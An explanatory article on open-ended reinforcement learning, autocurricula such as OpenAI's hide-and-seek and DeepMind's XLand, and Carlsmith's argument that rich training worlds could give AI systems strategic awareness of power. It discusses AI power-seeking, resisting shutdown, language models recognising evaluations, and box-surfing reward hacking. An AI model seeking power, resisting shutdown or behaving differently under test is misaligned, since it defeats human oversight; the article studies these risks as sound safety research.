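# Open-ended training environments, autocurricula and strategic awareness in reinforcement learners

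## Strategic awareness and the argument that rich training worlds could produce it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, using a numerical score of how well it is doing. Many such systems learn one fixed task, such as a board game. An open-ended training environment instead keeps producing tasks that are new to the learner but still within its reach. Sometimes these tasks arise because several learners keep adapting to one another, without a designer setting each challenge. Researchers call the resulting sequence of tasks an autocurriculum.

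In the literature on AI risk, a system has strategic awareness when it plans using a reasonably accurate model of what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Safety researchers care about this because power helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans and understands power may have reasons to seek it that its designers never intended. Whether open-ended training could produce such a system depends partly on how the learners work and partly on what their training worlds contain.

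### How a reinforcement learner learns

The agent is the system that learns and acts, and the environment is the world it acts in. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* describes a loop in which, at every step, the agent receives an observation (an often partial description of the state of the world), picks an action, and gets a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training changes the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

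Partial observations make this harder. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and the same view of a door could come from many different places, so the agent has to keep some internal record of where it has been. Some agents also learn a model of the environment, which predicts what will happen after a given action, and they plan by comparing predicted futures before they act. Others have only a policy that past reward has shaped. Both kinds can play very well, so good play is weak evidence about what is going on inside an agent.

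The quantity that the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Murphy calculates that with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86. With γ at 0.95 and ten steps a second, the agent in effect looks about two seconds ahead. The benefits of power tend to come late, and an agent that looks two seconds ahead has almost nothing to gain from an action whose benefits take an hour to arrive.

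Reinforcement learners usually train in episodes, which are runs of interaction from an initial state to a final one. When a new episode begins, the environment resets, and the agent typically resets its internal record too. The agent loses whatever position it had built up and keeps only the changes to its policy.

A curriculum is an ordering of tasks in which earlier ones prepare the agent for later ones. Designers can write one by hand, but self-play produces one automatically. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. OpenAI Five, a system for the team battle game Dota 2, learned this way without data from human games. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 80% of its games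 against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The OpenAI team included the older versions to prevent what it called strategy collapse, in which an agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor can rely on a narrow set of strategies and forget how to play against other opponents.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) adopts the working assumption that developers first train one large network to predict a large amount of data, much of it text written by people, and then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer tasks. Such a model has absorbed a large share of what people have written about the world before reinforcement learning begins, whereas OpenAI Five started with no human games to learn from.

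### Carlsmith's definition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith introduced the term "strategic awareness" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) as one of three properties that together make a system worth worrying about. The other two are advanced capability at tasks that confer real-world power, such as hacking or military strategy, and agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He calls a planner strategically aware if the models it plans with are broad and well-informed enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping various forms of power over humans and the real world. He defines power roughly as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment.

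He offers two questions as a rough test. One asks what the system could expect if it gained extra computing power, and the other asks what would follow if it resisted being shut down by people. A strategically aware system has models that would let it answer these about as well as humans can, and it uses those models to make plans.

Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees. A system might predict quite well what extra processors would do for its work but very badly how an engineer would react to a machine that resisted shutdown. Computing power has fairly regular effects, while the engineer has beliefs and colleagues and can push back. So there is no single threshold to cross, and "about as well as humans can" is a loose standard because humans differ so much on such questions.

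Carlsmith requires that the model feed into planning but does not insist on any particular algorithm. The system only has to do something close enough to planning that the difference does not affect predictions of its behaviour. Ngo and colleagues give a more detailed definition, in which a policy plans towards goals if it has internal representations of outcomes it could influence, has internal predictions about which high-level actions lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about some favoured set of outcomes. A single network could do all of this implicitly, without a separate planning module. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far existing reinforcement learners do this.

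Awareness of power is also different from a drive to get it. In a later essay, the second in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting about $10 million, and that she would have to go on the run afterwards. She may be right about all of this, but whether she goes ahead depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid getting caught. An AI system could likewise understand power well and have no overall reason to seize it.

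### What strategic awareness is not

People often conflate strategic awareness with situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of its own circumstances. *Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) defines a situationally aware model as one that knows it is a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. Carlsmith's definition in *Scheming AIs* (2023) is wider. It requires the model to understand that it is a model in a training process, what that process will reward, and the basic nature of the world in general.

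Current systems have a fair amount of situational awareness in the narrow sense. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), leading language models told evaluations from real deployments well above chance. On a subset of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview together gave an average probability above 0.83 that they were looking at an evaluation. This skill matters for safety testing, but a model could have it with no idea what control of a data centre would make possible. A system might also forecast the effects of a corporate takeover accurately but be very bad at noticing a test. The two notions overlap in the case of shutdown, because a system cannot predict the results of resisting shutdown without representing itself as something that people can shut down.

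Carlsmith cites an older concept, *Big-picture strategic awareness* from the online encyclopedia Arbital, as a close relative of his own. The Arbital concept combines an agent's understanding that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that programmers with predictable behaviour surround it, and that the wider world matters to its goals. Carlsmith's concept is more useful for thinking about training because it isolates the knowledge of power, so one can ask where that knowledge would come from.

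Planning in general is a much weaker property than strategic awareness. A program can search through thousands of possible futures without having any concept of a person. Skill at strategy is different from both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the phrase "strategic competence" for the ability to anticipate how others will respond, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when a first attempt fails. OpenAI Five arguably had much of this ability inside Dota 2, but none of it concerned the world outside the game.

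Carlsmith doesn't assume that a system playing a long strategic game plans the way a human player would. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the war game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he leaves open whether it represents the long-term consequences of its actions at all. His impression is that people who argue "humans need ability Y to do task X, so AI will too" have a poor track record.

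### Four cases

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the clearest example of a system without strategic awareness. Carlsmith counts it as a planner because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to wins. But the model covers only the Go board, so AlphaGo cannot represent the fact that more computing power would make it play better.

A self-driving car is a harder case because its model includes real people in the real world. Carlsmith says he hasn't looked into the matter, but as he understands it, the car combines route planning on a rather impoverished map with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road, and he thinks neither is broad enough to answer his two questions. A car that edges into a lane because the driver behind will brake is arguably exploiting its influence over a person, but only across a few metres and for a few seconds, so this would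 be a minimal form of awareness of power, if it counts at all.

A text model that can write a competent essay on how coups succeed may have excellent knowledge but does not use it. Carlsmith's example is a system like GPT-3 that continues the prompt "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:". The system produces a plan but does not qualify, because it does not choose its words to advance an objective of its own. This verdict applies to a model that only continues text. But developers now build agents out of language models, and in his later essay Carlsmith judges that existing AI agents meet many of the conditions for power-seeking, including planning and a model of the world good enough to recognise routes to power. He still distinguishes the ability to plan from behaviour that planning drives, since a language model may be able to plan even when something else produces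 its output.

The last case is a game agent that traps its opponents. In the hide-and-seek world of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), hiders learned to build shelters out of movable boxes, and seekers learned to get over obstacles with ramps. If a hider instead learned to wall the seekers into a corner with its boxes, it would gain power over them in a plain sense, because they would have almost no options left. It would still not be strategically aware, because its opponents are simple agents in a toy physics, and a model of them need not include anything about humans. The hider may not even have a model of them. Its policy might simply push a box into a doorway whenever the view looks a certain way, because doing so has led to reward before. One could test this by putting the agent in a room with an unfamiliar layout, where the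 usual shove leaves a gap. The agent should close the gap if it predicts where the seekers will go, but probably won't if it is acting on habit.

### The argument in four premises

The trapping agent is far from strategically aware, but training in a richer world could conceivably change that. Carlsmith mentions this idea briefly and credits it to Richard Ngo. The most efficient way to automate many tasks, especially those with little training data, may be to train planners in environments with many agents until they broadly understand how the world works, then fine-tune them for particular jobs. Applied to strategic awareness, the argument has four premises.

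1. **The challenges keep growing.** Without this, the agent masters its world and stops learning, probably long before it has any use for something as broad as a model of power.
2. **Some of the challenges reward power over people.** Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever pays, so a world of ever harder jumping puzzles would produce an ever better jumper.
3. **The agent learns a model of how that power works, not just reflexes.** A large stock of reflexes might win every game and still fail the definition, which requires planning with a model.
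4. **The model holds for real people.** An accurate model of simulated villagers could be badly wrong about an engineer standing next to a power switch.

If all four hold for some training world, an agent trained there would be strategically aware to some degree. The agent would not necessarily seek power in the real world, because that also depends on its goals and options.

The "people" in premise 2 could be scripted characters, other learning agents that stand in for people, or humans who take part in the training. Scripted characters and learning agents are easier to supply in the enormous numbers that reinforcement learning needs, but using them makes the argument depend more on premise 4, because the agent then has to apply what it learned about them to humans it has never met.

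### The rival account

A model may also acquire strategic awareness directly from text, without an elaborate training world. People have written a great deal about power, including histories of coups, business manuals, and papers on how engineers shut down and monitor AI systems. Carlsmith raises this possibility right after discussing multi-agent environments, and remarks that training on large collections of internet text seems ill-suited to limiting what systems understand about their strategic situation. In *Scheming AIs* he adds that developers could in principle leave some kinds of information out of the training data, but that they don't do so by default, and that the model may need the information for the tasks they want done.

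On this account, reinforcement learning in rich environments would still matter, but mainly because it would teach a model to act on what it had already read. Ngo and colleagues observe that large language models have a great deal of factual knowledge but do not reliably apply it. They expect the most capable systems to get better at identifying which knowledge is relevant to their own situation and at using it to choose actions. Premise 4 would also look quite different, since the knowledge would have been about real people from the start.

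The two accounts lead to different predictions. If the knowledge comes from the training worlds, an agent that learned from scratch, with no human text, images or video, should be able to develop a usable model of power over people once its world is rich enough. If the knowledge comes from human data, a pretrained model should give good answers to Carlsmith's two questions before any reinforcement learning, and later training should mostly change whether it uses those answers in its plans. Under either account, a developer would need to examine closely what the training worlds reward, but under the second, the developer would also have to decide what human data to train the model on. The knowledge could also come from both sources, and an agent that has had both kinds of training is poor evidence for either account unless someone tests it at each stage.

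## Autocurricula: agents that set one another's tasks

The argument's first premise requires challenges that keep growing. Designers can build new training worlds by hand, but Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, compare this work to video game design and doubt that it can keep up. They call the shortage of new challenges "the problem problem". They hypothesize that learners can sometimes supply one another with problems, because one agent's solution changes the world the others face.

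A solitaire version of Go illustrates this. The player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones hinder black's expansion. Black then has to deal with whatever white has most recently learned, and the game becomes deep enough to have occupied people for thousands of years.

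### Challenges from outside and from within

Leibo and colleagues use "challenge" to mean a change in how well a policy does compared with other policies. Suppose a predator's hunting technique works less well once its prey has learned to evade it. The predator now has a reason to try something new, even without built-in curiosity, because its old behaviour earns less reward. If its next technique then defeats the evasion the prey had learned, the two are producing an autocurriculum.

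The learner can be a single agent or a group. An exogenous challenge comes from outside the learner, when a rival changes its strategy. An endogenous challenge comes from within a group, when its members compete with each other or fail to coordinate. A single agent can face only exogenous challenges unless it has parts that learn separately.

Cooperation produces its own sequence of problems. Each member of a fishing community gains by catching more, but together they can destroy the stock. They can agree to punish overfishing, but punishment takes effort, and everyone would prefer to leave it to somebody else. So the community has to get people to do the policing, and may then have to monitor those who do it. Leibo and colleagues think such a chain could keep growing in scope and complexity. It is relevant to strategic awareness because the later problems are about who gets to sanction whom.

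They also cite a theory that human intelligence grew mainly because people needed to manipulate others to climb a dominance hierarchy, while those others were getting cleverer too. If the theory is right, an arms race between people has already produced strategic awareness once. But other social animals also have rivals, and Leibo and colleagues concede that nothing in their mechanism applies only to humans. They suggest that humans differ because our unusually long cultural memory lets innovations build on each other.

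### Hide-and-seek

The 2019 hide-and-seek experiment at OpenAI is the classic demonstration of an autocurriculum. Baker and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with randomly generated walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 40% are a preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move and no agent earns a reward. After that, the hiders get +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far from the play area. They get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

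The agents do have reason to prepare, though. The discount factor is 0.998, so from the first step of the episode a reward that arrives right after the 96 steps of preparation is still worth 0.998⁹⁶, or about 0.83 of its full value. All the agents share one policy, which learns by self-play. Its behaviour went through six stages:

1. Seekers chase, and hiders run away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders use the preparation phase to build shelters, pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
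3. After another 75 million or so, seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in.
4. About 10 million episodes later, hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to get on top of the box, and ride it to the shelter.
6. Hiders lock all the boxes in place before they build.

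The team had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The ride, which they call box surfing, works because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself even when it isn't standing on the ground, so if it grips the box underneath it, the two move together. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 collection of surprising results, separates reward hacking that exploits a flawed reward from reward hacking that exploits a gap in the environment to bypass the challenge. Box surfing is the second kind. It did lead to a new counter-strategy, so it kept the autocurriculum going. But a seeker that has learned to surf has learned something that is true only in the simulator, which is a small version of the problem with premise 4.

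The agents needed more than competition to get this far. In the team's scaling tests, the default model took 132 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth stage, and it never got there with batches of data a quarter of the default size. Variety in the arena also mattered, since only two stages appeared with one agent per team and no walls. During training, each agent had a critic, a second network that estimates future reward, which could see the entire arena. When the team restricted the critic to what the agent could see, training with the same amount of computing never got past ramp use. Baker and colleagues accept that the game as it stands probably has no seventh stage.

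### Comparison with curiosity, and five transfer tests

An agent can also learn without specific tasks through intrinsic motivation, a reward for exploring. Baker and colleagues tested a version that rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. The agent moved boxes a great deal when states were defined only by the boxes' positions, but much less when they included everything it observed, because almost any small change then counted as new. A designer therefore had to choose in advance which features were interesting. OpenAI's own account describes the curious agents as moving objects in a seemingly undirected way, while the hide-and-seek agents built things that people recognise as shelters.

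This is decent evidence that competition can direct exploration, but the designers supplied some of the direction by choosing a game in which boxes block the view.

To test whether the skills carried over, the team trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks, alongside agents that had first learned from intrinsic motivation and agents that started from scratch. For object counting, they froze the existing network and trained only a new output on top of it.

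| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than intrinsic motivation |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Work out the order in which four boxes must be locked | Slightly better than both alternatives |
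| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

These agents had built shelters over hundreds of millions of episodes, but that experience didn't help them build one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues think the skills were hard to reuse because they were entangled with the rest of what the network had learned. They also tested policies from each of the six stages. On lock and return, the policy from the last stage did 20% better than the one from the first. On the two construction tasks, a policy from before any tool use did about as well as the later ones. So the autocurriculum seems to have improved the agents' memory and navigation, but there is little sign that it gave them a general skill at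 building.

### When self-play improves, settles or circles

Hide-and-seek moved forward through its six stages, but agents can also keep beating each other without getting any better. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why. In the simplest kind of game, which they call transitive, each agent has a skill rating f, and the payoff when agent v meets agent w is the difference between their ratings:

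φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Suppose self-play starts with an agent rated 0, and each round produces an agent rated one point above its opponent, the previous agent. Agent 3 then beats agent 2 by one point and agent 0 by three, so an agent that beats the latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. Self-play keeps producing better agents for as long as ratings can rise.

If the game has a ceiling at 3, the ratings run 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. Once they reach 3, no change of strategy earns more than 0 against the latest opponent, and learning settles. Noughts and crosses has such a ceiling, because two players who know the game well always draw. Game theorists call this point a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

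Rock-paper-scissors has no skill ratings. Its payoffs, for the player named at the left of each row, are:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If the first agent plays rock, training against it produces an agent that plays paper. Training against paper produces scissors, and training against scissors produces rock. Each new agent beats the previous one, but the fourth plays the same move as the first.

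The usual remedy is to train against a pool of past opponents. With rock and paper both in the pool, paper earns an average of (1 + 0)/2 = ½ and scissors earns (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, so the learner stays with paper. As more copies of paper enter the pool, scissors becomes the better choice, and later rock does. Each switch changes the pool less than the last, and the pool approaches an even mix of all three, against which every strategy averages 0. Because each member of the pool still loses to some strategy, while no strategy beats the even mix on average, Balduzzi and colleagues measure the performance of populations as well as of individual agents.

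Most real games combine both patterns. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. A learner can improve, but it can also cycle among strategies of similar strength without improving, and they argue that this is why training needs populations of agents.

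Experiments in simulated sumo wrestling support this. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), agents that trained only against the latest opponent did worst, and agents that also met older ones did better. OpenAI Five played against its past versions for the same reason. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that if all past opponents are chosen equally often, the agent spends much of its time beating very weak ones. Prioritised schemes therefore choose opponents according to how likely the agent is to beat them.

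*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve small programs that fight for control of a simulated computer in the game Core War. Each round produced a new program that had to beat earlier champions. When the programs faced up to ten past champions instead of only the latest one, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%. The programs also became better against human-written opponents they had never faced.

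But their behaviour changed less and less from round to round, partly because one more opponent makes little difference to a large pool. Separate runs also drifted towards similar behaviour, which surprised the team. A pool of past opponents can stop a learner from cycling through the same strategies, but it doesn't guarantee anything new to learn, because remembering more opponents doesn't add moves to the game.

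### Recent work with pretrained models

Much of the recent work starts from language models, which already contain human knowledge. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on zero-sum text games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and improved their scores on reasoning tests by up to 10%. Such transfer isn't automatic, and *Stratagem* (2026) warns that a model may win through rules of thumb, such as "King beats Queen", that are useless outside the game.

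A greater variety of games seems to help. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write new games, expanding the three from *SPIRAL* to 29 families. Training a small model to imitate a larger one's play on these games raised its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. Imitating the larger model on only the three original games gave 60.6, and imitating it on material unrelated to games gave 60.8. So most of the improvement probably came from copying a stronger model, with the extra games and the self-play adding about two points each.

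Models can also write problems for each other, with one posing tasks at the limit of what the other can solve. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that such systems collapse by default unless something controls which data enter training and ties the reward to reality. Hide-and-seek avoided this problem because the simulator determined whether a seeker could see a hider.

*Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) uses a pretrained model to choose training tasks for learners that control teams of troops in StarCraft battles. After each stage of training, the model receives a video of a battle, the win rate and a list of past tasks, and recommends what the team should practise next. In one case, the team had lost every battle on a task, so its win rate gave no sign that it was close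 to winning. The video showed that the team had gained a clear advantage in numbers and then seemed to panic against the last enemy. The model kept the team on the same task, and the team's win rate rose to about 80%.

To test the method, they gave the trained teams further practice on three maps that had not appeared in any curriculum. The figures are average win rates at the end:

| Choice of training tasks | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
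|---|---|---|---|
| Coach with video | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| Coach with text only | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| No earlier tasks | 40% | 4% | 16% |

Video clearly helped on two of the maps. But its advantage over a random choice of tasks is beyond doubt only on the second, because there were five runs per method and the results varied a lot. The coach picks tasks from an existing set, and the enemy is the game's built-in AI, which doesn't learn, so the method isn't an autocurriculum in Leibo and colleagues' sense, although Pantè and colleagues call it one. The judgement about what is worth learning comes from a model already trained on human data.

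### What the hiders know

Ramp defence is the stage of hide-and-seek that comes closest to premise 2. A hider that locks a ramp away benefits only because a seeker could have used it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* makes the general point that agents in a competitive environment have reason to control resources that would be useful to their opponents. The designers also made control unusually easy to keep, since one action locks an object and the other team can never unlock it. The hiders only had to learn which objects to lock and when.

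A variant of the game produced behavior much like that of the trapping agent in the previous section. The seekers earned reward by collecting food, and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes, although Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance. When the two had finished, the third fetched a box without blocking the other hiders' way out.

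Like the imagined trapping agent, these hiders may have predicted where the seekers could go or merely acted on habit, so their behaviour doesn't show that they understood confinement. Agents from the main game were not replaying a fixed routine, because they still did fairly well with more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had met in training, but a flexible habit could also explain that.

The shelter test counts somewhat against the more generous reading, since an agent with a general idea of enclosing something should have had an early advantage in enclosing the cylinder. The test isn't decisive, because an agent could have such an idea in a form that further training didn't reuse. Baker and colleagues did not test whether the network represented the seekers' options. A researcher could check whether the network's internal activity predicts which parts of the arena the seekers can still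 reach, and whether altering that activity changes what the hiders lock. The existing results show that the hiders restrict other agents, but not that they represent control as such.

Another difficulty is that pretrained players may already know what a game appears to teach them. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS, agents built on pretrained models played hide-and-seek and recorded what they had learned in playbooks for the next round of agents. Within a handful of games, they were using ramps and building shelters. But these models already had general knowledge of tools, so even if a playbook explained very well why the ramps should be locked away, that would be weak evidence that the agents had learned the reason from the game.

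## Generated task spaces: XLand, the Adaptive Agent and learned curricula

Hide-and-seek stopped at six stages, partly because it was only one game. An agent might keep learning for much longer if a program generated new games and arenas for it. DeepMind tried this in two large projects, XLand in 2021 and the Adaptive Agent in 2023. Developers now usually build general-purpose agents on pretrained models instead, but the two projects are still useful evidence for the four-premise argument because their agents learned from scratch in an enormous number of tasks, without human data.

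### How XLand builds a task

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is the starting state of a small 3D arena. A program lays out floors and ramps on a grid, then adds movable objects and up to three players. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds, and the tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting position.

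The game gives each player a goal, which is a statement about the arena that is either true or false at any moment. It consists of simple conditions such as "I am holding a purple sphere" or "the opponent is near the yellow cube". Several conditions linked by "and" make up an option, and a goal can have several options linked by "or". If φᵢⱼ is 1 when condition j of option i holds and 0 when it doesn't, the reward at each step is

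r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ

The minimum over an option's conditions is 1 only if they all hold, and the maximum over the options is 1 if at least one option is fully satisfied. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so no player can earn more than 900 points.

In this language, the seeker's goal in hide-and-seek is "I see the opponent" and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". Players know their own goal but not anyone else's. They don't observe their reward, so they have to judge from what they see whether they have succeeded.

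Changing only the co-players can change which strategy is good. Suppose an agent and one co-player each have the goal of holding either a purple or a yellow sphere. If the co-player takes the purple sphere, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player tags on sight, the agent may need to hide or tag first.

These ingredients combine into a huge number of tasks. Stooke and colleagues calculate that a nine-by-nine grid of tiles has more than 10¹⁶ usable layouts, and that about 200 basic conditions give more than 10³⁷ two-player games, even with at most three options of three conditions each.

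### Choosing tasks and keeping score

Most of these tasks are useless to any particular learner because they are far too easy or far too hard. XLand therefore tests each candidate task before the agent trains on it. The agent and a control policy that acts at random each play ten episodes. The task passes if the agent seldom scores highly but usually beats the control policy, and the control policy does badly. One possible setting would reject any task on which the agent ever scores above 450, and any on which it fails to beat the control policy by at least 2 points in all ten episodes.

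The right thresholds change as the agent improves, so the team trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, the team copied its network and settings to the weaker agent, altering the settings slightly. The best agent of each generation became a teacher for the next generation and joined the pool of co-players. The first two of the five generations repeatedly practised achieving a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged them to explore.

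Scores are hard to compare across such different tasks, since 300 points might be excellent on one and poor on another. Stooke and colleagues divide each score by an estimate of the best achievable one, calculated from agents they have already trained. They then compare agents by percentiles instead of the average. Suppose agent A gets 100% on four fifths of the tasks and 0% on the rest, while agent B gets 70% on every task. A has the higher average, but its score at the 10th percentile is 0%, against 70% for B. The rule, which favours agents that rarely fail completely, counts an agent as better only if it does at least as well at every percentile up to the median and strictly better at one of them. Neither A nor B qualifies, since A scores lower at the 10th percentile but higher at the median.

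### What the XLand agents could and couldn't do

According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which came from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. On tasks that the team had kept out of training, the final agent earned some reward 95% of the time. Its normalised score was 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. (A score can exceed 100% because the yardstick comes from other agents.)

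Performance depended heavily on the choice of training tasks. In a comparison of training methods, Stooke and colleagues found that removing the population lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 20%, and also switching to a simpler network lowered it by about another 30%. Removing only the task filter from the full method lowered the score by about 65%.

The team also built 42 test tasks by hand. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp, a situation that could never arise in training. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another, it shuffled three cubes for most of a minute until they were in the right arrangement, and then stopped. This could be deliberate experimentation or a general habit of moving objects around until the goal looks satisfied. DeepMind says that the behaviours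 often appear accidental, although they occur consistently.

The agents also treated stronger and weaker players differently. In a version of the game of chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, later agents cooperated more with copies of themselves but dominated much earlier versions more often. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this is because cooperation requires two competent players, which is a simpler explanation than the agents sensing whom they can dominate.

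The agent's failures are more informative about strategic awareness. In some tasks, it had to build a ramp to cross a chasm, but it fell in and stayed there. No training world had contained a place without a way out, and the agent behaved as if it could never get trapped.

In another task, the agent had to get a co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player was following it around, so the agent only had to walk there, but it never worked this out, even after 200 billion steps of general training. Stooke and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others want and believe. After about 30 minutes of further training on this one task, the agent reliably led the co-player to the right floor.

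The task filter may be partly responsible. Most of the test tasks on which the agent never scored required it to make a co-player hold something or stand on a particular floor, and Stooke and colleagues judge these impossible even for a human if the co-player doesn't cooperate. A filter that keeps only tasks on which the agent already beats random play would tend to exclude such tasks. This filtering is sensible for efficient learning, but it means a curriculum can keep growing while leaving out much of what premise 2 requires.

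### Regret-based environment design

XLand's filter depends on thresholds for what is too easy or too hard. Regret-based environment design instead uses a single quantity, the agent's regret on a task, which is the gap between the best achievable return and the return the agent gets. The best achievable return on a newly generated maze is usually unknown, so *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) estimates it with a second learner.

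Their method is called PAIRED. The agent they want to train is the protagonist, the second learner is the antagonist, and a third network, the designer, places the walls, the start and the goal. For an environment θ, with U for an agent's return, the estimate is

Regret(θ) = U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ)

The designer and the antagonist learn to increase this number, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. Each agent makes several attempts, and PAIRED compares the antagonist's best return with the protagonist's average return.

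As an example, suppose that reaching the goal pays 1 minus 0.01 for every step taken, and never reaching it pays 0. The designer is considering three mazes:

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy: an open room, with the goal 10 steps away | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Impossible: walls on every side of the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Just beyond the agent: a few turns, with the goal 20 steps away, which the protagonist reaches in one attempt out of four | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

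The designer earns reward only for mazes just beyond the protagonist's ability. If it were rewarded only for making the protagonist fail, it would do best by walling off the goal, and the protagonist would learn nothing.

The regret objective also discourages the designer from making mazes far too hard for the protagonist. A maze with a shortest path of 50 steps that only the antagonist can solve has a regret of 0.50, compared with 0.60 for the 20-step maze. Its regret is lower because even a perfect run takes longer. Once the protagonist has mastered the 20-step maze, that maze's regret falls to 0 and the harder one becomes the better choice. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves. POET, an earlier system that also generates environments for its learners, uses hand-chosen reward thresholds to discard unsuitable ones.

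Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on human-designed mazes. Its protagonist solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents that had trained against a designer trained to make them fail solved the same mazes in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents that had trained on random layouts solved neither. Dennis and colleagues also proved that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the antagonist and designer jointly respond as well as possible, the protagonist's policy minimizes its worst-case regret. But training several networks against each other doesn't always reach an equilibrium. And if neither agent can solve a maze, the estimated regret is 0 even when a solution exists.

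### Better estimates and moving targets

Many later methods do not use a designer network. Prioritised level replay generates environments at random, estimates the agent's regret on each, and trains the agent repeatedly on those with the highest estimates. The method therefore depends heavily on the quality of these estimates.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, especially in larger environments. Their own estimate did better, particularly when combined with a generator that receives more frequent feedback while it builds a level. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, use a teacher that generates levels from a summary of what the student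 can do, so it needs fewer interactions with the student.

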